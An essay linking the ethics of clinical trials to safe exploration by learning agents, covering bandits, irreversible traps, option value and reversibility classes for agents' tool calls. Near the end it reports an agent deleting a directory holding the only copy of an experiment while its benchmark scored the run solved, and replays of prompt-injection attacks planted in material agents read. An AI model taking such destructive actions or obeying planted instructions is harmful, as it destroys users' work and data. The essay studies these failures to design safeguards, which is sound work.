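# When a learning agent may explore actions that could cause irreversible harm: what the ethics of clinical trials suggests

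## How machines and medicine learn by trying things

Suppose a hospital runs a program that recommends drugs for a severe infection and learns from the patients' outcomes. The usual drug cures about 30 patients in 100. A newer drug might cure more, but it might also kill people who would have lived on the usual one, and nobody can find out without giving it to someone. When a patient arrives, the program must recommend one of the two drugs.

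A program of this kind is a learning agent, which means it chooses actions, observes the results and adjusts its later choices. It is exploring when it recommends the new drug partly to find out what the drug does, and not only because the drug looks best now. Most mistakes made while exploring do little damage, but here a wrong guess can do irreversible harm, meaning damage that no later action can undo or make good to whoever suffered it. Medicine has built rules and institutions to decide when such a step may be taken, on whom, how often, and with whose permission. Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of the problem mathematically.

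### The problem in its simplest form

A simplified model of learning by trial and error is the multi-armed bandit, named after the one-armed slot machine. The agent has several options, called arms, each with an unknown success rate. It picks an arm, collects a reward (say 1 for a cure and 0 for anything else) and picks again for the next patient. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe the resulting tension between exploration and exploitation. Exploration means accepting a possibly worse decision now to gain information that will improve later ones, while exploitation means using the information the agent already has.

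Exploring can put lives at risk, but exploring too little can also leave patients uncured. Suppose the usual drug cures 30% of patients and a new drug cures 45%, though nobody knows the new drug's rate yet. An agent tries the new drug once and from then on always picks the drug with the better record. There is a 55% chance that the first patient is not cured. The new drug's record is then zero out of one, so the agent never uses it again, and about 150 fewer of the next 1,000 patients are cured than if they had received the new drug. Raghavan and colleagues call such an agent greedy. They write that it does badly in the worst case but often does well in practice, and they prove that it comes close to the best possible performance when the people it serves vary enough to provide the missing information without deliberate exploration.

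Regret puts a number on this kind of loss. It is the gap between what an agent achieved and what some comparison policy would have achieved, a policy being a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. For bandits the usual comparison is with always choosing the best arm. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give a formula which, for *T* patients and arms with cure rates *p*, amounts to

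$$\text{regret} = T \cdot \max_k p_k - \mathbb{E}[\text{cures among the } T \text{ patients}]$$

If the hospital splits 100 patients evenly between the two drugs, it can expect 37.5 cures (15 from the usual drug and 22.5 from the new one). The better drug alone would have given 45, so the regret is 7.5 cures.

One standard goal is an agent whose regret per patient shrinks towards zero in the long run, whatever the true cure rates are. Villar and colleagues point out that such an agent must keep trying every arm for ever, because a run of bad luck could always have hidden the better one. This does little harm on a website, but in a hospital it means that some future patient will get a drug that everyone has good reason to think inferior.

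### When an action changes what comes next

In a bandit problem, what happens to one patient changes the agent's knowledge but not the next patient's prospects. Real decisions often lack this convenient feature. The more general model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a transition law that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action.

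In a small model, a learning agent treats one patient for a week. The possible states are stable, critical, recovered and dead, and each morning the agent can give the usual drug, give the new drug or wait. The new drug might move a stable patient to "recovered" more often than the usual one does, and occasionally to "dead". No action leads out of "dead", which makes it a trap, a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve.

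Whether a patient's death counts as a trap depends on what the designer includes in the model. In the bandit version, the agent records a failure and moves on to the next patient with its own prospects intact, although the death is just as irreversible for the patient. A designer can set the reward for a death at minus 1,000, but an agent that maximises a sum of rewards will still accept the death if enough cures offset it.

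### How a trial works

A patient's recovery after taking a new drug is weak evidence that the drug works, since the patient might have recovered anyway. Nardini (2014), in *The ethics of clinical trials*, explains the randomised controlled trial as a way to provide a comparison. One group receives the experimental treatment and a control group receives a placebo or the standard treatment, and ideally the groups differ in no other way. Trialists call these groups arms, the same word that bandit theorists use. Random assignment prevents investigators from steering healthier patients towards the drug they favour, and often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which arm. Ethicists usually defend random assignment by appeal to equipoise, which is uncertainty or disagreement among informed experts about which option is better.

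People settle more before a trial starts than before the hospital's program starts. Researchers first write a protocol, which fixes the objectives, design and statistical methods. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must then approve the study before researchers may enrol anyone. It must also approve later changes to the protocol, unless waiting would leave an immediate hazard in place. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of an international standard, recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside the medical sciences and one who is independent of the institution. The sponsor, who takes responsibility for starting and financing the trial, may also set up an independent data monitoring committee. This committee reviews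 the results at intervals during the trial and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop it, but the sponsor makes the decision.

Drug trials increase people's exposure to a new drug in phases. In the United States, a developer must first send its animal data and protocol to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review them. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold" if, for instance, participants would face unreasonable risk. The sizes and rates below come from *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research.

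| Phase | People | Length | Purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, mostly healthy volunteers | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Efficacy and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Confirming a benefit, finding rarer side effects | About 25–30% |
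| 4 | Several thousand patients | Not fixed | Safety after approval | |

Cancer drugs are an exception to the first row, since researchers test them in patients from the start. Multiplying the rates shows that roughly six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Most early volunteers are therefore testing a drug that will never reach a pharmacy. The general difficulty, according to Nardini, is that trial participants bear the risk while later patients get most of the benefit.

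Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration by algorithms in nearly the same way. They treat it as a burden that a system's future users impose on the present one, because an algorithm would pass over the action that currently looks best only for the sake of those future users.

### A shared origin

In 1933 William R. Thompson proposed what became the first bandit algorithm as a way to choose between two medical treatments. He hoped for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", as quoted by Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*. Under his rule, the experimenter uses the results so far to calculate the probability that the new treatment is better, then gives it to the next patient with that same probability.

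A very small case shows the mechanism. The usual drug has cured one patient of two, and the new drug has cured both of its two. Assume that before any results came in, every cure rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely for each drug. The probability that the new drug is better is then

$$\int_0^1 3\theta^2\,(3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3)\,d\theta = \tfrac{9}{5} - 1 = 0.8$$

where 3θ² describes what two cures in two patients suggest about the new drug's cure rate θ, and the bracket is the chance that the usual drug's rate lies below θ. So the next patient gets the new drug with probability 0.8. If that patient takes it and dies, the same calculation gives 22/35, or about 0.63, for the patient after that. The death enters as one failure, on a par with an infection that merely failed to clear. Thompson's rule spares people the worse treatment on average, which was his aim, but it has no separate place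 for harm that is worse than failure.

Sokolova and colleagues simulated the rule eight times with true cure rates of 30% and 45%. The share of patients on the better arm gradually rose above half as evidence came in. Changing the share of subjects sent to each arm as results accumulate is called adaptive allocation.

Medicine mostly settled instead on trials that gave patients fixed odds of landing in each arm. The James Lind Library's *Mainland's Elementary Medical Statistics* singles out one notable early use of randomisation, the streptomycin trial that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948, fifteen years after Thompson's paper. Villar and colleagues trace the mathematical work from Thompson through Herbert Robbins in 1952 and Richard Bellman in 1956 to John Gittins and David Jones, who published an optimal solution to the classic problem in 1974. Gittins and Jones went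 on to call clinical trials the "chief practical motivation" for the subject, according to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014). Yet Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had applied the bandit model to an actual trial, though trialists had occasionally used simpler forms of adaptive allocation. Thirty years earlier, the statistician Peter Armitage had suggested that either the theoreticians were working on the wrong problem or the trialists were culpably unaware of the theory, or both.

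Technology companies rediscovered Thompson's rule in the 2000s and now use it widely, for example to divide web traffic between versions of a page. Sokolova and colleagues infer that the case for adaptive allocation must be at least as strong in medicine, where more is at stake than advertising revenue. That inference seems too quick. Higher stakes make it more valuable to move patients off a bad arm, but websites can explore freely because a bad guess only loses them a click. Their success is weak evidence about how to explore when a bad guess could kill a patient.

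### Experiments that run themselves

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) were among the first to ask how research ethics applies to programs that choose experiments on millions of people. Online platforms had experimented on their users for years, and Facebook had drawn public controversy for it. Bird and colleagues were concerned about new systems that experiment autonomously in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They asked how people should design such systems, how the systems affect users, and why some common safeguards fail to work on them. In their talk, they applied three principles from the Belmont Report, which a United States commission published in 1978 after a series of research scandals: respect for persons (protect users' autonomy), beneficence (minimise the risk to them) and justice (distribute the risk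 fairly). Bird and colleagues mainly posed questions, and later work took up individual parts of the problem. For example, *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) raises the concern that some groups of patients may carry more of the burden of exploration than others.

As worded in the talk, all three principles protect users. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was a bystander, someone an experiment can harm who is neither its subject nor its operator. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) treats the crash as a failure of safe exploration. The label is a little loose, since the car was not trying out a manoeuvre to see what would happen. But the company was collecting miles on public roads to train its system, which put other people's lives at risk. Trial rules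 are less helpful here, because the European guideline tells researchers to focus on the risks of taking part in a trial, and a pedestrian is not a participant.

Speed is another difference. Under the guideline, ethics committees decide at announced meetings with a quorum present, and review a running trial at intervals that suit its risk. An agent that acts once a second takes about 2.6 million actions in the 30 days that the American regulator allows itself for one application. No committee can rule on each of those actions, so it would have to approve a range of actions in advance, and something much faster would have to detect when the agent leaves that range.

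A learning agent may also run as many copies at once. Raji and Dobbe report that Tesla trains new models on data from cars it has sold and sends the update to all its vehicles together. A thousand copies of one agent with the same policy are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, perhaps before the first bad result has come in. Doctors trying a new drug make more varied mistakes, and the early ones can warn the other doctors. The simple bandit model leaves out the risk of simultaneous mistakes because it assumes that the agent sees the outcome of each choice before it makes the next. An update can also correct every copy at once, but only after somebody has noticed the error.

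## Why trial and error cannot be made safe by itself

When a bandit algorithm picks a bad arm, it loses one round and can use what it learned in the next. The standard proofs that learning algorithms do well rely on this ability to recover. In an environment with traps, a mistake may be permanent, and then no order of trying actions can substitute for knowledge the agent lacks.

### What counts as a trap

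*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time, however well the agent behaves once it is there. In one example, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the starting state, while action *b* sends it to a state where the reward is 0 for ever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* have exchanged roles. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can only find out by acting, and its first action may trap it permanently.

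Suppose the agent starts with *a* with probability *q*. Over *T* steps its expected regret is at least (1 − *q*)*T* in the original environment and at least *qT* in the swapped one. These add up to *T*, so every algorithm has an expected regret of at least *T*/2 in one of them, and tossing a coin is the best it can do. Adding a third action that does nothing and gives a reward of one half per step would not help, since the agent would also give up *T*/2 by choosing it forever and would learn nothing by choosing it for a while.

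To identify the actions that lead into traps, Kosoy uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward *n* steps ahead count for γⁿ of the same reward now. Let *V*(*s*, γ) be the best discounted average reward that any policy can get from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) the reward in that state. The best the agent can still get after taking action *a* there is

$$Q(s,a,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',\gamma)\big]$$

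where *s′* is the next state. As γ approaches 1, the distant future comes to dominate the average, and *Q* approaches a limit *Q*⁰. The actions that avoid traps are the ones that maximise this limit:

$$\mathcal{A}^0(s) = \arg\max_a Q^0(s,a)$$

In the original environment, *Q*⁰ is 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so only *a* qualifies. The definition doesn't quite match irreversible harm, because an action that permanently lowers the best attainable average from 1 to 0.99 counts as leading into a trap even if it hurts nobody.

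*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to permanently high reward, the other to permanently low reward, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither risk trying it nor neglect it.

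### Trying everything

One response is to lower the bar. Instead of demanding low regret from the beginning, a designer could ask only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Theorists call this asymptotic optimality. The strong form requires that, in every environment ν with computable probabilities,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

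where *h* is the history so far, *V*\* the best value available after that history, and *V*^π the value that the agent's policy gets. Both terms start from the same history, so an agent stuck in a trap passes the test, because nothing better is available there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this forgiving standard is ruinous. Their theorem covers any event *E* that depends on the agent's history. With probability 1, either *E* happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause *E* with at least some fixed probability. If *E* is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the latter "incapacitated".

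The proof depends on a "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the agent tries some course of action, such as jumping off a roof, five times and then never again. Its whole history also fits an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth jump, then pays the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes the sixth jump misses that reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal in that environment, although its designer guaranteed that it would be in all of them. It must therefore jump a sixth time, and by the same reasoning a seventh, without end. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

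The theorem has three conditions. First, the guarantee must cover every computable environment, so the conclusion may not hold for an agent that can rule some of them out in advance. Second, the real environment must contain no situation that gives near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Third, nobody can reset the agent. A weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over time, leads to nearly the same result. One agent that satisfies it is derived from Thompson's 1933 rule. This agent draws a whole environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again.

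The theorem does not establish when the fatal attempt will happen, though. It might come after a thousand steps or after more steps than any machine will ever run, and an engineer needs to know which. "Incapacitated" is also a loaded word. Cohen and colleagues concede that it does not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself, and operators who lock an agent out of the drug cabinet have incapacitated it on purpose. The result seems more useful when *E* is harm to somebody else. If *E* is a patient's death from a dose that the agent chose, then an agent with this guarantee will sooner or later cause such a death unless something removes the opportunity.

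### How small risks add up

The last step of that proof also applies to agents that have no need to try everything, as long as they act often enough. If each action carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the actions are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them safely is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$$

or 36.8%. To keep that chance at 99%, the risk per action would have to be about 1 in 100,000. An agent that acts once a second for 30 days would need about 1 in 260 million, and its operators would need to see more than 700 million clean actions before they could be 95% confident of a rate that low.

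In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent maximises the product of its payoffs instead of their sum. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Because the probabilities are conditional, their product is exactly the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, even when the steps are not independent.

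Plaut, Zhu and Russell also show why the usual target, sublinear regret, is too lax. It requires only that the average regret per step shrink to zero. An algorithm that makes √*T* fatal errors in *T* steps meets this target, yet it makes 1,000 fatal errors in a million steps. They instead require the total regret to go to zero.

For AI agents, independence is a doubtful assumption anyway. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. After a wrong step, the next was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. These figures cover mistakes of all kinds, and irreversible ones may follow a different pattern. If they cluster in the same way, an action that normally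 has a 0.1% risk of causing irreversible harm could have a risk of more than 1% straight after an error. Clustering also means that, for the same total number of harmful actions, more runs contain none.

### How standard guarantees get round the problem

Theorists can prove that learning agents will perform well under certain assumptions, which Plaut and Liévano-Karim's paper categorizes. Many proofs assume that the agent returns to its starting state after each episode, as a game program gets a fresh board after a loss. A simulator can be fully reset, so a lot of risky exploration should happen there. But Kosoy objects that a simulation of surgery or a spacecraft may miss some of the intricacies of the physical world. In a real hospital, restarting the program would not undo harm to a patient.

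Where there are no resets, theorists often assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. They call such an environment communicating. Its diameter *D* is the expected number of steps, by the best route, between the two states that are furthest apart. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, still need an assumption of this sort when they compare an agent with the best long-run average reward. They cite a proof from 2008 that no algorithm can guarantee regret below roughly

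$$\sqrt{D\,S\,A\,T}$$

with *S* states and *A* actions. In the model of one patient's week, no route leads out of "dead", so *D* is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Errors that are recoverable only in principle are nearly as bad. With that model's four states and three actions, and a diameter of a million steps, the bound exceeds *T* itself for about the first 12 million steps, up to a constant factor. Losing everything would satisfy it.

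Some researchers change the yardstick instead. Zamir and colleagues also study γ-regret,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s_t) - r_t\big]$$

which compares the reward at each step, *r*, with the best average that the agent could still get from the state it is actually in. (Here *V*\* is a discounted sum, and the factor 1 − γ turns it into an average.) This needs no assumption that errors are recoverable. But in Kosoy's example, an agent that takes the fatal action loses at most one step's reward by this measure. From then on the best possible reward is 0, the agent gets 0, and its regret is 0. An agent that has walked into Hell counts as a success. The mathematics is sound, but a hospital that relied on it would be measuring the wrong thing.

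Other proofs rely on the agent knowing in advance either exactly which actions are dangerous or one policy that is certainly safe. The two closest results that Plaut, Zhu and Russell found using a safe policy also need periodic resets and an agent that can observe how dangerous its actions were. Medicine's nearest equivalent to a safe policy is the standard treatment. The hospital's program can fall back on it, but it provides no information about the new drug, and a treatment safe for adults may not be safe for infants.

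The remaining option is help from a mentor, a person or system that the agent can ask what to do. Kosoy's guarantee requires a mentor who never enters a trap and has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action. Nobody can promise that a mentor will meet these conditions with a drug that no doctor has ever given.

### A gamble that pays on average

An agent can also act on its best estimate of the odds, without guarantees, but it may well stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent tests an uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward. It then values the safe action at 0.5 and another test at less than 0.46, so it never tests again. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable given their theorem.

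With other odds, the same kind of agent is reckless. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step. An untried action gives 0 per step forever with probability *p*, and 2 per step forever otherwise. The agent cannot go back after trying it. The expected reward from trying it is 2(1 − *p*) per step, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is below one half. A risk-neutral agent, which maximises expected reward, will therefore accept a 49% chance of never receiving any reward again. Making the agent more patient does not change this, because discounting affects both options equally.

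Whether that is a defect of the agent or of the reward depends on what the zero stands for. If the numbers include everything that matters, and whoever chooses also bears the loss, the gamble is hard to fault. People take such chances with their own businesses. If the zero stands for a death, the reward is wrong. The designer can replace 0 with −*L* per step, and the agent then gambles only when

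$$2(1-p) - Lp > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{1}{2+L}$$

With *L* = 98 it accepts risks below 1%. Raising *L* lowers the threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

The reward often leaves out the harm. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. Better estimates of *p* would not have helped, because an agent has no reason to avoid a loss that doesn't affect its score.

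The agent has to estimate *p* even when nobody has tried the action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent built for cases where nothing justifies choosing a single probability. It can keep a set of probabilities and judge each action by the least favourable one. Suppose experts put *p* anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. An agent that averages over that range uses 0.35, expects 1.3 per step and gambles. A worst-case agent uses 0.6, expects 0.8 and stays with the safe action.

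In tests on simple problems whose state does not change, Aryal and colleagues found that their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. But if the set includes *p* = 1, as it might for a truly new drug, a worst-case agent never tries the drug, and the hospital goes on curing 30 patients in 100. The main flaw in the original gamble seems to be the reward, but correcting the reward would still leave the designer without a value for *p*.

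### What waiting is worth

The prospect of learning more is itself a reason to delay an irreversible step, as Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry (1974) showed in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. The usual illustration is a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later but can never restore once it is developed.

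Take the gamble above with *p* = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, and express every value as an average per step. Acting now is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Now suppose that after one step the agent will learn, at no cost, whether the untried action is good. It can take the safe action once and then choose with full knowledge, which is worth

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times (0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1) = 1.792$$

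If the agent waited a step and learned nothing, it would get 0.01 + 0.99 × 1.6 = 1.594. The difference of 0.198 between waiting with and without learning is the value of the information, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves that this value is never negative, because a choice made after learning is on average at least as good as one made before. The proof does not assume risk aversion.

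So in this example, the risk-neutral agent that would accept a 20% chance of ruin today does better to wait if the answer will arrive within 28 steps. If the answer is one step away, waiting is better whenever *p* is above about 1%. Arrow and Fisher treat irreversibility as reducing the benefits of acting, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs. They did not conclude that irreversible actions are always wrong.

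Waiting loses its advantage if the agent can learn what the action does only by trying it. Waiting is then worth 1.594, against 1.6 for acting, so the agent should take the risk at once. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, raised this point in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called learning independent if the information comes with time or from separate research, and dependent if it comes only from the irreversible act. They agreed that dependent learning strengthens the case for taking the irreversible action at least in part.

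Economists have since had a similar argument about AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), society learns about the dangers of a new technology over time, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that adoption brings a benefit of 1, that there is a 35% chance it also causes damage of 3, and that the second of two periods counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Adoption then does slightly more harm than good on average in the first period. If society would learn about the harm just by waiting, the planner should wait. If it can learn only through use, the planner in Gans's model should adopt the technology fully when it can be withdrawn later,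 and at roughly half scale when it cannot. Adoption is "reversible" in this model if the planner can stop it, even though stopping does not undo the harm people have already suffered.

Learning by acting is of little use to a single agent facing a trap, because the agent discovers the trap by falling in. The information can still help others. Suppose that 1,000 patients face the same gamble, and that the new drug either works for all of them or kills them all. If one patient takes it while the other 999 wait a step, the average value is again 1.792, to three decimal places, but that one patient runs a 20% risk of death. Fisher and Hanemann stress that how much action it takes to learn something is an empirical question. In Freeman's model, any amount, however small, is assumed to reveal everything.

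Some harms take time to appear, so the absence of harm soon after the first patient is treated doesn't prove safety. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study experiments that may cross an unknown threshold and trigger a catastrophe that becomes visible only after a random delay. For example, warming may already have doomed the Greenland ice sheet without anyone being able to tell. They call the probability that past experiments have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy" of the past. If that probability starts at 20% and the delay averages ten steps (with an exponential distribution), ten steps with no visible catastrophe lower it only to about 8%. Liski and Salanié find that when the legacy is large and precautions can still limit the damage, it is better to retreat until the probability has fallen, after which experiments can resume. If precautions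 would achieve little, a large legacy favours continuing and collecting the benefits while they last.

Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal plants of a forest without anyone clearing it.

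## Learning what can be learned without the irreversible step

Medical ethics required this long before economists named it. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and their judgment set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments on people, which became the Nuremberg Code. The second condition is that an experiment should yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". The third is that researchers must build on animal experiments and on what they already know about the disease. Drug developers still test on cells first, then on animals, and only then on people.

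Almost any drug trial, taken as a whole, meets the necessity requirement, because researchers can't fully learn how a drug works in people without testing it in people. The requirement rules out more when researchers apply it to each question separately. If they can learn in a dish that a drug kills liver cells at a certain concentration, they shouldn't learn it from a volunteer. Delay can also harm patients, since those who arrive during the laboratory work may miss a better drug.

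The designer of a learning agent can likewise ask whether the agent could find out what each uncertain action does by taking steps it can undo, studying records or a simulator, or asking someone who knows.

### Which actions an agent can take back

An agent can freely try any action it can undo, as long as nobody gets hurt in the meantime, so the designer first needs to know which actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the calls that AI agents make to software tools into five classes.

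| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a complete record of the earlier state, which no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to a result the user accepts | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget that someone has approved |
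| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No step can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act alone |

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. A call the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. The agent may take an R4 action only if a person authorises it.

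Deleting a file and sending a message each take an agent one short command, but a backup can reverse only the deletion. The agent can restore the file if it saved a copy first, has the right to put it back, and nobody outside saw or acted on the change. Without the copy, the deletion may be irreversible. Once a recipient has read a message, deleting the stored text does not make them forget it.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme with four classes but counts a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction can fix an email with the wrong meeting time, but not one containing a patient's diagnosis. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a user who changes their mind can still get an acceptable result, while Waghmare and Sufi also consider who has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi's test seems better when the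 harm may fall on someone other than the user.

Restoring even a good saved copy can erase changes that others have made since it was saved. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy to undo the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work, and where the two edits overlapped, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action destroyed the row, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

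Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox could restore the text but Safari could not. None of the three recovered text from a richer editor. An action's class therefore depends on the setting and the time, and a restorable action can later become irreversible.

Reversibility is also separate from severity, as Waghmare and Sufi stress. A program that switches off a ventilator can switch it on again five minutes later and leave the machine unchanged, but the patient may be dead. Whoever assigns the class has to consider the action's effects on people.

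Waghmare and Sufi drafted a classification of 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 therefore holds more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These were first judgments, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the 73 that differed, 67 were more cautious.

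They then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents on two benchmarks. In 949 of these, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The researchers could trace a successful attack to a specific action in 29 runs. A simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have paused 18 of those actions for approval. Waghmare and Sufi's guard would have paused all 29, because once an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard would also have paused only 18 if it had treated a visit to a web page as ordinary reading rather than a possible leak.

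The guard would have requested approval 1,904 times in the 1,209 runs without an attack. That is only nine more requests than under the simple rule, but both average about three requests for every two harmless runs.

Zhai and colleagues argue that planning, however clever, can't remove the consequences of an irreversible step once the agent has taken it. Designers can change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or arrange the work so that the irreversible step comes last. A travel-booking agent designed to work in that order would compare fares, check passports and draft the itinerary before it paid for anything. The person who approves such a system needs to know where it stops to ask and how it recovers, but developers seldom publish this. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly explained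 how the agent's tools work, six explained where it stops for a check, and two explained how to recover from a wrong action. Some developers may have controls that they don't describe in public. Shi and DiFranzo add that a check made after the payment or message has gone out records consent too late.

### What records and simulators leave out

For an action that the agent cannot take back, a designer can look at what happened when other people took it. Suppose doctors have already given a drug to 200 patients and cured 84 of them, or 42%, while the usual drug cured 270 of 900, or 30%. The new drug looks clearly better. But the doctors gave it mostly to patients who were only mildly ill:

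| | New drug | Usual drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 81 of 180 cured (45%) | 150 of 300 cured (50%) |
| Severely ill | 3 of 20 cured (15%) | 120 of 600 cured (20%) |
| All patients | 84 of 200 cured (42%) | 270 of 900 cured (30%) |

The new drug did worse in both groups. Hospitals record how ill their patients are, so a statistician can correct for that. But doctors also choose treatments based on things nobody records, such as how a patient looked that morning. A statistician can't correct for those, and more records of the same kind would repeat the error.

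Records are also silent about choices that nobody made. If the earlier doctors chose drug *a* for a patient of type *x* with a known probability *b*(*a* | *x*), then a statistician can estimate how a new policy π would have done from *n* recorded rewards *r*:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{b(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Suppose the new policy would give the drug to every infant, and the doctors gave it to one infant in ten. Each infant who got it then counts ten times, to stand in for the nine who got something else. If the doctors never gave it to infants, *b* is zero and the records contain no treated infants to stand in for the rest. A new drug has not been given to anyone, so *b* is zero for every patient.

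A recording also can't show what would have followed if the agent had acted differently. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a pause at the third step doesn't change the later steps, though a real refusal might have led the agent to take different ones. Their 29 out of 29 is therefore a count of pauses rather than of attacks prevented.

A simulator avoids this problem because the agent can try any action in it and see the result. The simulator can also reveal traps its makers did not foresee, if those traps follow from rules they built in. For example, a simulated hospital that models drug interactions correctly may show that three prescriptions, each harmless alone, are fatal together.

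A simulator cannot reveal a trap that depends on something its makers left out. Suppose one patient in 100 lacks an enzyme and dies from the new drug, and nobody knows about the enzyme. These deaths have a probability of zero in the simulator, so they never occur there, however many times the agent runs it. The output would be the same if the real drug were harmless. In Bayesian terms, the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it should not change anyone's opinion about which is true. More runs only give a more precise estimate of what happens in the simulator.

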